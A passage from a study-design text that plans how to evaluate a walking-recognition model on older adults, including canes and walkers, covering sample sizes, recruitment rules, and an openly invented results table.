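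The minimum number of participants per group depends on how much accuracy varies between people. The confidence interval for users of walking aids in Ustad and colleagues' study suggests a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10, a group needs 18 test participants for a margin of error of 5 points. The plan is to test 20 people and train on 20 others, so each group needs at least 40. If a pilot study found a standard deviation of 15, the test group alone would need about 38.

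The study needs 200 people, with 160 older adults in four groups and 40 younger adults for comparison. If a fifth of the recordings are unusable, the researchers have to enrol 250. They recruit until every group is full rather than sampling at random, because if 10% of older people used canes, a random sample of 160 would include only about 16 cane users.

The recordings follow these rules:

- Two sites each record all five groups, with the same sensors, tasks and labelling rules.
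- Everyone takes part on two days and uses their own walking aid.
- Sessions are short and take place where people live. Ray and colleagues describe a study that recorded even bathing this way, with a researcher following at a distance.
- Pain and slow walking are not reasons for exclusion. The researchers turn away only people for whom taking part would be unsafe, and record how many they turn away and how many refuse.

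They then report the share of walking that each model recognises, by group. The results below are invented.

| Group | Share of users | Old model | Retrained model | Test participants below 70%, retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid, 1.0 m/s or faster | 50% | 94% | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| No aid, slower | 25% | 85% | 92% | 1 of 20 |
| Cane or crutch | 10% | 82% | 90% | 1 of 20 |
| Walker or rollator | 15% | 62% | 86% | 3 of 20 |
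| **All users, weighted by share** | | **86%** | **93%** | |
| Younger adults, for comparison | | 96% | 96% | 0 of 20 |

The old model would average 81% across the four older groups without weighting, because the plan deliberately oversamples people who use walking aids. For walker users, the generalisation gap falls from 34 points to 10. The margin of error on each gap is about 6 points, so the remaining 10-point gap is probably real.

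To check that the type of people, and not just the amount of data, made the difference, the researchers retrain the old model twice more, once with the 20 younger adults added and once with the 20 walker users. Each person contributes the same amount of data. The researchers then compare the two versions on the walker users in the test set.

If the researchers can find only 12 walker users for the test, the margin of error for that group grows to more than 6 points. They should report the wider margin instead of adding cane users to reach 20, since the two groups move differently.
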